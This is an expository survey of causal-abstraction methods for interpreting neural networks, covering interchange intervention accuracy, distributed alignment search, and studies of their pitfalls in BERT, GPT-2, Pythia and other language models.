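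Let *R* be 1 if the premise has the more specific word (dog, then animal) and 0 if it has the more general one. Let *N* be 1 if both sentences contain "not" and 0 if neither does. The output *Y* is 1 for "entailment" and 0 for "neutral". The intended model and a shortcut model, in which "not" always means no entailment, are then

$$Y_{\text{intended}} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } N = 0 \\ 1 - R & \text{if } N = 1 \end{cases} \qquad Y_{\text{shortcut}} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } N = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } N = 1 \end{cases}$$

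| Premise | Hypothesis | Intended | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| She owns a dog. | She owns an animal. | entailment | entailment |
| She owns an animal. | She owns a dog. | neutral | neutral |
| She does not own a dog. | She does not own an animal. | neutral | neutral |
| She does not own an animal. | She does not own a dog. | entailment | neutral |

The models disagree only on the last pair. If the test data contain no pairs like it, both models get a perfect score.

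Swapping internal states can distinguish the intended model from the shortcut model using only pairs that both label the same way. For example, the base could be "She does not own a dog" and "She does not own an animal", and the source "He ate fruit" and "He ate an apple". Both models label both pairs "neutral". Replacing the state that should hold *R* in the base with the same state from the source gives the network *R* = 0 from the source and *N* = 1 from the base. The intended model then predicts "entailment", while the shortcut model still predicts "neutral".

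Most swaps are less useful, as the full set of combinations shows:

| "Not" in base | *R* in base | *R* from source | Intended model predicts | Shortcut model predicts | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 1 | 1 | entailment | entailment | no |
| no | 1 | 0 | neutral | neutral | no |
| no | 0 | 1 | entailment | entailment | no |
| no | 0 | 0 | neutral | neutral | no |
| yes | 1 | 1 | neutral | neutral | no |
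| yes | 1 | 0 | entailment | neutral | **yes** |
| yes | 0 | 1 | neutral | neutral | no |
| yes | 0 | 0 | entailment | neutral | **yes** |

The usual summary of such a test is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,\,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[f_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = C_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

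*D* is the set of pairs of base input *b* and source input *s*. *f* is the network's output for *b* when the state at location *L* is taken from *s*. *C* is the causal model's output for *b* when variable *V* is set to its value in *s*. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

If the eight combinations are equally common, a network that follows the shortcut has an IIA of 75% for the intended model, because the two models differ in only two rows. Even a location that the network never uses gets 50% when the network answers correctly, because swapping its state doesn't change the output, and the intended model predicts no change whenever the base and source have the same *R*. An IIA of 75% can therefore look like substantial support for the intended model even when the network is using the shortcut.

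### Negation in BERT

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) ran this kind of test on BERT. They built a dataset, MoNLI, by replacing a noun in sentences from SNLI with a more general or more specific one. It has 2,678 sentence pairs, of which 1,202 contain "not" in both sentences.

After training on SNLI, BERT was right on 94.4% of the pairs without "not" and 2.2% of the pairs with it. The shortcut model predicts 50% on the pairs with "not", because it always answers "neutral" to them and half of them are neutral. BERT seems to have ignored "not" and answered from the word relation alone, which gives the wrong answer every time "not" is present. Only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences, so BERT had little opportunity to learn how "not" changes the answer. But adding MultiNLI, which has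 about 18,000 such examples, hardly changed the result.

Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on some of the pairs with "not" and tested it on others whose nouns had never appeared with "not" in that training. Accuracy on these held-out pairs was 90.0%, and accuracy on SNLI fell only from 90.8% to 90.5%. Memorising labels for particular word pairs can't explain this result, but the result doesn't show that BERT computes the relation between the words and then reverses it.

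Their swapping experiment used the intended causal model, which has a single internal variable for the word relation. They considered 36 possible locations for this variable, three in each of BERT's 12 layers: the vectors for the two nouns and for a marker at the start of the input. A probe could recover the relation from 34 of them. After trying random swaps at every location, they chose the hypothesis noun's vector in layer 3 and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for each ordered pair of examples.

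The intended model did not hold for the whole dataset, so they searched for groups of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted output. Each group had to contain both word relations. With only one relation, no swap should change the output, so even a vector the classifier did not use would pass. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If each swap had produced a random output, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would have been below 10⁻⁸.

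That comparison rules out pure chance, but it treats the swaps as independent, which is unlikely when many of them involve the same words. The largest group covers under 4% of MoNLI and only 13 of its 69 more specific nouns. However, a single failed swap excludes an example from a group, and the search was not exhaustive and did not cover other locations. The result is good evidence that a few clusters of words share an interchangeable state, but it doesn't show how BERT handles the rest.

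### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction. A causal model is an abstraction of a network if we can match its variables to parts of the network so that intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching part. The alignment map is the function that translates activations into a variable's value.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of a network that checks whether two numbers, *a* and *b*, are equal. It computes two activations, max(0, *a* − *b*) and max(0, *b* − *a*). Both are zero if the numbers are equal, and exactly one is positive if they aren't. The alignment map therefore has to read both activations and return "equal" when they match. Swapping only one of them would not reliably swap the equality variable.

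Geiger, Lu and colleagues generalized the approach in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Their procedure is to write down a causal model, search for a part of the network that matches each variable, and test the match with swaps. In their simplest example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it starts by adding the first two and stores their sum at some location. If so, with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), replacing the base's state at that location with the source's should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

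The main experiment used a much harder inference task, with artificial sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The correct label depends on how words like "every", "some" and "no" interact with negation and adjectives. The causal model moves up a tree, computing the relation between matching words, then matching phrases, and finally the two sentences. BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on new examples, while an older recurrent network reached 46.3%.

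Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and tested all one million ordered pairs at each candidate location. As before, they looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap matched the causal model, and at least one swap had to be one that should change the output. They found a sizeable group in BERT for almost every phrase in the tree. The recurrent network's groups were much smaller.

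The swapping test was also more selective than probing. Probes could detect the relation between the two sentences' object noun phrases (such as "bread" and "stale bread") at nearly every location, but only a few locations passed the swapping test.

During training, however, BERT also had to label the relation between each pair of matching phrases, and without this extra task its accuracy fell to 54.5%. The researchers had therefore taught it the intermediate steps that they later found inside it. A network can also learn to answer correctly without organising its states as the causal model does. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a BERT trained with extra examples answered the same kind of question with excellent accuracy but had a very low IIA. Training on the swaps themselves brought both scores close to 100% when the swaps were made in layer 6 or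 later.

### Searching for the right part of a representation

The swaps described so far replace whole vectors or chosen sets of activations. But a variable may be spread over many activations that also carry other information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It computes

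$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. These formulas rotate the point (*x*₁, *x*₂) by 20 degrees.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, setting the first input to 1 should change the answer to "true". But replacing *h*₁ in the base (−0.34) with *h*₁ from the source (0.60) gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If we first rotate both vectors back by 20 degrees, their first numbers are exactly *x*₁. Replacing the base's first number with the source's and rotating the result forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the answer becomes "true". The network therefore represents the first input separately, but spreads it across two activations.

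Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose a layer and a number *k* of dimensions for the variable.
2. Run the base and the source, and multiply each representation by a rotation matrix.
3. Replace the first *k* numbers of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
4. Rotate the result back and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the network's output with the one that the causal model predicts, adjust the rotation to reduce the difference, and repeat with other pairs.

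If the rows of *Q* are the first *k* rows of the rotation matrix, steps 2 to 4 replace the base representation *r*ᵦ with

$$r' = r_b + Q^{\top} Q\,(r_s - r_b)$$

where *r*ₛ is the source representation. The difference between base and source is thus added only within the chosen subspace, and the rest of the base stays the same. The training loss is

$$\ell(Q) = -\sum_{(b,\,s)} \log p_Q\big(C_{V \leftarrow s}(b) \mid b, s\big)$$

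where *p* is the probability that the network gives, after the swap, to the causal model's answer. Training changes only the rotation, while the network's weights and the causal model stay frozen. The researcher chooses the layer and *k* by hand, although a later version called Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns how many dimensions to swap.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that had learned to compare pairs. Given four objects, it answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural causal model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for this model in the first layer, compared with 0.60 for a search over groups of individual neurons. An alternative causal model, in which the network stores the identity of the first object, scored about 0.5.

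### The relation, or the two words?

The results for negation were less clear. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT until it solved MoNLI perfectly, then used DAS on the vector for the marker at the start of the input. In layer 9, they found one subspace for the word relation and another for "not", with an IIA of 1.00. This looks like strong support for the intended model, much stronger than the 2020 evidence, which consisted of groups of at most 98 examples.

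But a rival model, whose only internal variable is the identity of one of the two nouns, reached 0.96 in the same layer. Geiger and colleagues then searched inside the word-relation subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into parts for the individual nouns (IIA 0.98). They concluded that the apparent representation of the relation was a "data structure" holding two words. The small network's variable for a matching pair did not split this way; the IIA for object identity inside it was about 0.5.

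The swap alone couldn't show whether the state held the relation between "fruit" and "apple" or only the words themselves. Moving both words from the source to the base lets a later layer compute the relation, so the output is the same either way. Any state that contains everything needed to compute a variable can pass a test for that variable.

BERT may compute the relation after layer 9, or look up the pair of words in some other way, so this doesn't mean that it uses a shortcut. All these scores are the best of three runs on the swaps used for training, so they may be somewhat optimistic. A flexible enough search can also raise IIA even in an untrained network, as Geiger and colleagues found when the network was very large relative to its input.

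*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares DAS with other ways of locating variables. The benchmark has four tasks: completing sentences about two named people, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Every submitted method uses the same pairs of inputs for the swaps, and the final scores come from private test data. For the task with names, those data include names that aren't in the public data.

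DAS located causal variables best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a representation as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. DAS has an advantage because its training uses the causal model's predictions, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without information about which variable will be looked for. The benchmark shows that DAS is good at finding a variable someone has specified, but choosing the right variables to look for is a separate problem.

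### When a causal model fits only some inputs

An intermediate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is hard to interpret because the causal model could be nearly right for every input, or exactly right for some and wrong for the rest. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) allows different causal models to describe different inputs.

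Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Up to layer 4, swapping internal states could replace each number separately, and by layer 11 only the total remained. Between those layers, hypotheses that the network had already added two of the three numbers had intermediate scores. The hypothesis that it adds the first two numbers first scored better than those starting with another pair, but it did not fit every input.

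A combined model assigns each input to one of several simple causal models. One of these is a trivial model whose only variable is the final answer. It fits perfectly at every layer but doesn't show how the network gets the answer. A combined model can always raise its IIA by assigning more inputs to the trivial model, so Pîslar and colleagues report both the IIA and the share of inputs assigned to the other models.

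On a second task, which was to work out the truth value of short logical expressions, single models covered at most 50% of the inputs when the required IIA was 100%. Two of the combined models covered 75% and 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, every model covered all the inputs, so an IIA of 80% could not distinguish between them.

Combining causal models adds freedom, which should improve results somewhat. The procedure assigns inputs to models based on which swaps succeeded, and the logic task has only 64 possible inputs. To show that this division of inputs reflects something in the network, researchers would need to predict which causal model applies to a new input before testing swaps on it.

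*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds this step. The researchers connect two inputs if swapping internal states between them, in both directions, produces the outputs the hypothesis predicts. They then search for a densely connected group of inputs and train a classifier to predict whether new inputs belong to it. Their simplest test used a GPT-2 small model trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between symbols in the input. They deliberately started with a crude hypothesis, that a certain location held the final answer, which had an IIA of 0.78.

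In the group where the hypothesis worked, "A and B" was almost always false, so the final answer was the same as C. In most of the remaining inputs, "A and B" was true. This suggests that the location held only C. We can check this by calculating the IIA we would then expect. A, B and C were each true half the time, so "A and B" was true a quarter of the time. If the location holds only C, a swap fails when C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between the two inputs. The probability of that is 0.5 × 0.375, or about 0.19, so the expected IIA is 0.81, close to the observed 0.78.

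Li and colleagues then added "A and B" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which recovered the whole calculation. The swaps showed that the network used "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)". These expressions have the same truth value for every input, so testing ordinary outputs could not have distinguished them. In the "not" example, by contrast, a researcher could have distinguished the models by writing a sentence of the missing kind.

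They also applied the method to the language model Gemma-2-2B, which had to answer questions such as "Who filled a cup?" after reading about ten people and their drinks. They hypothesized that the model retrieves the answer by its position in the list. The hypothesis held in both directions for only 24% of input pairs, and it worked mainly when the answer was near the beginning or at the very end. Selecting new inputs by a simple position-based rule gave an IIA of 90%, and selecting them by sparse autoencoder features gave 98%.

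A high score within a group can be misleading, though. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace that holds the language spoken in a city. IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything, so a subspace the model doesn't use would also score high. The 2020 study of "not" avoided this problem by requiring every group to include both word relations.

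### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

A network that solves familiar inputs by computing certain variables may be more likely to fail on an unfamiliar input when it doesn't compute them properly. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. One task was to determine whether an item's price lay between two limits.

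The paper's best method first uses DAS to locate a variable on familiar inputs. It then takes the variable's state from a new input, inserts it while the model processes several familiar inputs that it had answered correctly, and checks whether the outputs change as the causal model predicts. The more often they do, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new input is right. The method needs no examples of wrong answers.

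Huang and colleagues changed the inputs in ten ways, such as by adding typing errors or translating the names. The swapping method predicted correctness best in eight of the ten cases and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. When they changed the currency in the price task, its AUROC was 0.856, compared with 0.631 for the model's own confidence and 0.627 for a probe on the last word of the prompt. The method did less well on exam questions from many subjects. Even on the familiar versions of these questions, its AUROC was 0.785, compared with 0.810 for confidence, probably because the questions share little besides their multiple-choice format.

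Locations with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this trend broke down as IIA approached 1. Some early layers had very high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, perhaps because the model computes those variables whether or not its final answer is correct.

These results suggest that the located variables matter beyond the inputs used to find them, but they don't show that the variables are the intended ones. The method checks whether the network is still doing what it did on familiar inputs. If the network relied on a shortcut there, it could keep using that shortcut and be consistently wrong.

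### Causal models that nobody wrote down

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this family of methods "what-then-where", because researchers first propose an algorithm and then search for it in the network. The test can therefore compare only causal models that someone has proposed. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add useless steps.

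Before Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on sentences with "not", it appeared to answer from the word relation and ignore "not". Suppose a researcher tested such a network against only the intended model and the shortcut model from the beginning of this section. After a swap, the network's answer would depend only on the source's word relation, so with the eight combinations equally common, its IIA would be 50% for the intended model and 75% for the shortcut model. The researcher might conclude that the network treats "not" as a sign of no entailment, when it ignores "not".

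The missing 25% is at least a warning. Sorting the swaps would show that the shortcut model fails only when the base contains "not" and the source's premise has the more specific word, and this pattern could lead the researcher to the right rule. A perfect score gives no such warning. Although DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the word relation, Geiger and colleagues discovered that the state held two separate words only because they had also specified and tested that possibility.

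## When does an internal intervention mislead?

A high IIA shows that swaps change the output as the causal model predicts, but the swap may create that change through a process that never occurs when the network runs normally.

### A route that ordinary inputs never use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with a tiny network that copies its input. From a number *x*, it computes three activations and an output:

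$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Let the base be 1 and the source 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping *h*₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Swapping *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone changes nothing. Now swap along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂, which is *v* = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The source has 2.83 more of *v* than the base, so the swap gives

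$$(1, 0, 1) + 2.83 \times (0.71,\ 0.71,\ 0) = (3,\ 2,\ 1)$$

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as after swapping *h*₃. This works for every pair of inputs, so *v* would have an IIA of 100% even though it doesn't change *h*₃. The swap turns half of the difference in *h*₁, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in *h*₂. Makelov and colleagues call *h*₁ disconnected, *h*₂ dormant, and the result an interpretability illusion.

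Suppose instead that *h*₁ records which hospital an X-ray came from (0 or 1), *h*₂ is still always 0, and *h*₃ measures signs of disease. The output is still 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, so the classifier does not use the hospital. But swapping along *v* from an X-ray with hospital 1 into one with hospital 0 adds 0.5 to both *h*₁ and *h*₂, which raises the output by 1. An auditor who searched for a direction along which swaps make the output depend on the hospital would find *v* and wrongly report a shortcut.

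Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with a phrase like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that it does this partly by passing on whether the repeated name came first or second. This information travels through the residual stream, a running total that each layer takes as input and adds to.

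They used DAS to look for the name's position in the residual stream after layer 8 and inside that layer's MLP, a block that computes 3,072 activations and combines them into 768 numbers for the residual stream. The earlier work had found that this block contributes little to the task. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds. At 100% the preference is gone on average, and above 100% it has reversed.

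| What the swap replaced | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three swaps have similar effects. In the MLP, replacing everything made the model slightly more confident in the right name, although replacing one direction halved its preference. Most of that effect disappeared without the disconnected part of the direction. (No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there they removed the part that has no effect on three components known to matter for the task.)

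Makelov and colleagues expect the effect to be common. When a block combines 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, at least 2,304 dimensions of those activations cannot affect the block's output. If a cue is in the residual stream when it reaches the block, some of those dimensions will probably vary with the cue. The block will also have a direction that could change the model's output in the intended way. DAS can combine that direction with the dimensions that vary with the cue, whatever the block normally does. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the block's weights with random numbers.

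### Illusion or geometry?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that such directions will be common, but don't consider them illusions. Activations vary with the input in many directions, and there is no reason to expect the next layer to use all of them.

They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it can reject a genuine direction. In the copying network, the direction of *h*₃ is (0, 0, 1). It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects it. Swapping along the second part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, whereas swapping along the full direction raises it to 5, so the test would wrongly classify *h*₃ as an illusion.

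The 1.8 depends on the length of the vector. Swaps along a direction normally use a vector of length 1, and scaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that scaling would widen the gap, but scaling closes it. Their conclusion about this network still holds, because the test doesn't distinguish *h*₃ from *v* either way. Both give 5 with scaling, and *v* does better than *h*₃ without it, giving 2.6.

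Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, because rotating its three activations can put *v* in the place of *h*₃. They think the distinction is meaningful in a real network, where such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

Wu and colleagues find the evidence from real networks weak. The direction in the MLP changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large fall in log odds can also mean little. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, pointing out that several components often contribute to one answer, so three that each removed half of the preference would reverse it.

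A second experiment made the larger GPT2-XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wu and colleagues object that the experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to force the source's answer, so it is not evidence of how the model recalls facts.

Part of this disagreement is about what a successful swap should show. The direction in the MLP is partial evidence that someone can control the output through these activations. To show that a classifier relies on a cue, though, the swap has to reproduce something that happens on ordinary inputs. Replacing the whole MLP had no such effect, which suggests that the block doesn't normally pass on the name's position.

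The block may contain two signals about position that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the same would have to be true of almost every MLP between where the network computes a cue and where it uses it. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, and using other methods to check what a direction does.

### When the alignment map is too flexible

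DAS only rotates a representation before swapping part of it, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts and digital images can.
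2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these reasonable for modern networks, though they mention exceptions to the second and third.

The "not" example from the previous section shows what goes wrong. Suppose the data contain only the three kinds of sentence pair that the intended model and the shortcut model label the same way. The base contains "not" and has the more specific word in its premise, while the source has the more general word in its premise. Swapping the source's word relation into the base combines "not" with a more general word in the premise, a combination that no pair in the data has.

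The map must then turn this combination back into activations. No input produces the combination, so the data don't determine which activations the map should return. One map can return activations that lead to "entailment", as the intended model predicts, while another returns activations that lead to "neutral", as the shortcut model predicts. Both maps would have an IIA of 100% on the same network, so the swaps could no longer distinguish the two models.

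*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* had already shown that several algorithms can fit one network. The theorem extends this to every algorithm for the task, but only when the maps are unrestricted.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice by building them from small reversible neural networks. They returned to the sentences with two names and used Pythia, a family of language models with published copies from many stages of training. The causal model had one variable, which recorded whether the first or second name was repeated. IIA reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These untrained models could not do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do it.

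They also trained maps for a small network on the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% even when the network's weights were random. In the trained network, rotations gave lower scores in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stores its comparisons. This pattern disappeared with the more flexible maps, which reached nearly perfect IIA in all three layers.

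Sutter and colleagues caution that their theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. When they tested a map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, IIA was low. But the maps did work on ordinary test sets, so testing on new examples similar to the training data is not enough to expose the problem.

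### Which maps should count?

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by discussing a circuit for the same task of comparing two pairs. The circuit computes the final answer *y* from all four objects in one step. It also records in *a* whether the first pair matches, but never uses *a*. It doesn't compare the second pair separately.

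In the circuit itself, *a* has no effect on *y*, but a simple recoding makes it look as if it does. Let *b* be 1 if *a* and *y* are equal and 0 if they aren't, so that *b* always indicates whether the second pair matches. Suppose both pairs match, so *a*, *b* and *y* are all 1. If we then set *a* to 0, its value on another input, and keep *b* at 1, translating back requires *y* to equal *a*, so *y* becomes 0. This is the right answer for one matching pair and one that differs, and a step-by-step algorithm would predict it too, but here the translation produced it.

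Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the step-by-step algorithm in a minimal sense, since the recoding lets someone control the circuit. But they don't think every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what a system does with new inputs and after further training. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces step by step, we would expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. Such predictions will probably fail if the recoding has little to do with how the system normally operates.

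They therefore don't limit maps to any fixed class and expect the right limits to depend on the system and the task. They cite Huang and colleagues as evidence that rotations can be good enough, since that group used variables found with rotations to predict a language model's mistakes on altered inputs.

Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the maps in the theorem are very hard to learn. Sutter and colleagues tested three algorithms on the small network, and their results fit this suggestion for only one, the algorithm in which the network stores the identity of the first object. IIA for that algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, while the flexible maps worked well for the other two.

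Researchers still dispute whether there is a good reason to allow only rotations. In the largest Pythia model they tested, Sutter and colleagues found that IIA with linear maps rose during training much as the model's accuracy did, whereas IIA with the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. This seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Even with linear maps, IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so these maps may also have been learning part of the task.

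Restricting the map can also cause a search to miss a variable that the network uses. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store sequences in a nonlinear form, which a search limited to rotations could fail to find. They knew of no variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

Testing on new inputs seems a better criterion than linearity, because it excludes maps that only memorise. But nobody has settled how different the new inputs must be. Passing the test also doesn't show that a classifier uses the intended concept, since a shortcut can pass it too.

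### States that the network never reaches

Erasure can leave a representation that no real input would produce. A partial swap may do the same, even though swaps seemed to avoid this problem, because it combines activations from two inputs. In the copying network, every input gives activations of the form (*x*, 0, *x*), so (3, 2, 1) never occurs.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is hard to keep an intervention within the states a network naturally produces. Suppose those states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that exhaustively swapping coordinates between natural states produces some states outside the natural region for almost any shape, except a box aligned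 with the axes.

They also measured the effect in real networks with three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of representations, replacing a representation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and applying Boundless DAS. All three produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

Such divergence can be harmless, as when moving *h*₁ from 1 to 3 in the copying network has no effect on the output. Grant and colleagues call moving *h*₂ from 0 to 2 pernicious because it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. They stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect the final output may still mislead someone who wants to know what an intermediate layer computes.

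A first remedy was to add a penalty for unnatural states to the training of Boundless DAS. This reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. However, the penalty applied to all divergence, so it didn't identify which divergence was harmful.

### Planting hidden pathways

Tests for pernicious swaps are difficult to evaluate because nobody knows which swaps in a real network are pernicious. Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

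Each planted unit activates only when a certain combination of activations exceeds the highest value it reaches on any test prompt. The units are therefore inactive on the test prompts and don't change the model's answers. An intervention can push that combination above the threshold, and the unit then affects the answer. Liu and Chen could switch the units off and repeat the intervention. If the intervention produced the expected answer only with the units on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

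They ran 1,405,500 interventions and tested several ways of detecting these false successes. The simplest measures how far the altered representation is from its nearest natural neighbour. Their own method looks at later layers instead. It forces each activation in the later MLPs back into the range seen in natural runs that gave the same answer, and measures how much support for the answer disappears:

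$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max(0,\ m - m_{\text{clamped}})}{m_{\text{typical}}}$$

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. *m* is the log odds in favour of the answer after the intervention, *m*<sub>clamped</sub> is the log odds after the later activations are clamped back into range, and *m*<sub>typical</sub> is the median margin on natural inputs. Suppose that after a swap the log odds in favour of "she" are 6, clamping reduces them to 1, and the typical margin is 4. HPC is (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25, so unnatural activity contributed more than a typical margin.

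The table gives the range, across the four models, of each method's average AUROC for separating false successes from genuine ones on the pronoun task. The last column is for a version that first moves the later activations towards similar natural states and then clamps them.

| Planted pathway | Distance from natural states | Clamping | Moving, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units | 0.21–0.38 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
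| Acts through one existing neuron | 0.25–0.40 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Spread over 64 neurons | 0.31–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Spread over 128 neurons, each within its natural range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |

Distance from natural states was worse than guessing at identifying false successes, which tended to be closer to those states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine change of answer often needs a larger one. An auditor who discarded only the most unnatural-looking swaps would therefore have kept many false successes.

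Clamping worked when the pathway pushed single neurons outside their natural range, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00 across both tasks. These scores are high partly because clamping new units that are silent on every prompt switches them off, which is almost the same operation that Liu and Chen used to label the false successes.

The fourth kind of pathway is a harder test because each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual. Clamping was unreliable on this test. First moving the activations towards natural states helped on both Pythia models, but on the pronoun task this method reached only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen.

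### How often does this happen?

DAS often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the altered models, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on the first three kinds of pathway. The model's own mechanism was available, but the planted pathways were easier to use. On the "is" or "are" task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen.

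A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced the problem in GPT-2, the only model tested. The share of pronoun successes that depended mainly on a planted pathway fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less effective when DAS could not use the directions that carry the real signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways.

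These figures show what DAS does when a convenient hidden pathway exists, but not how often real networks have one. Liu and Chen therefore also measured the share of successful interventions with an HPC above 1 in the unaltered models. For standard methods, including ordinary DAS, it was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and Pythia, and zero in Qwen. They then prevented DAS from using either the direction in which representations vary most or the one ordinary DAS had found. It still succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, never with an HPC above 1. The real signal probably extends over more directions than they excluded.

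In Qwen, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task exceeded the threshold under the same restriction. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway, they can't confirm that the model never uses the mechanism. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself, which would make HPC too high.

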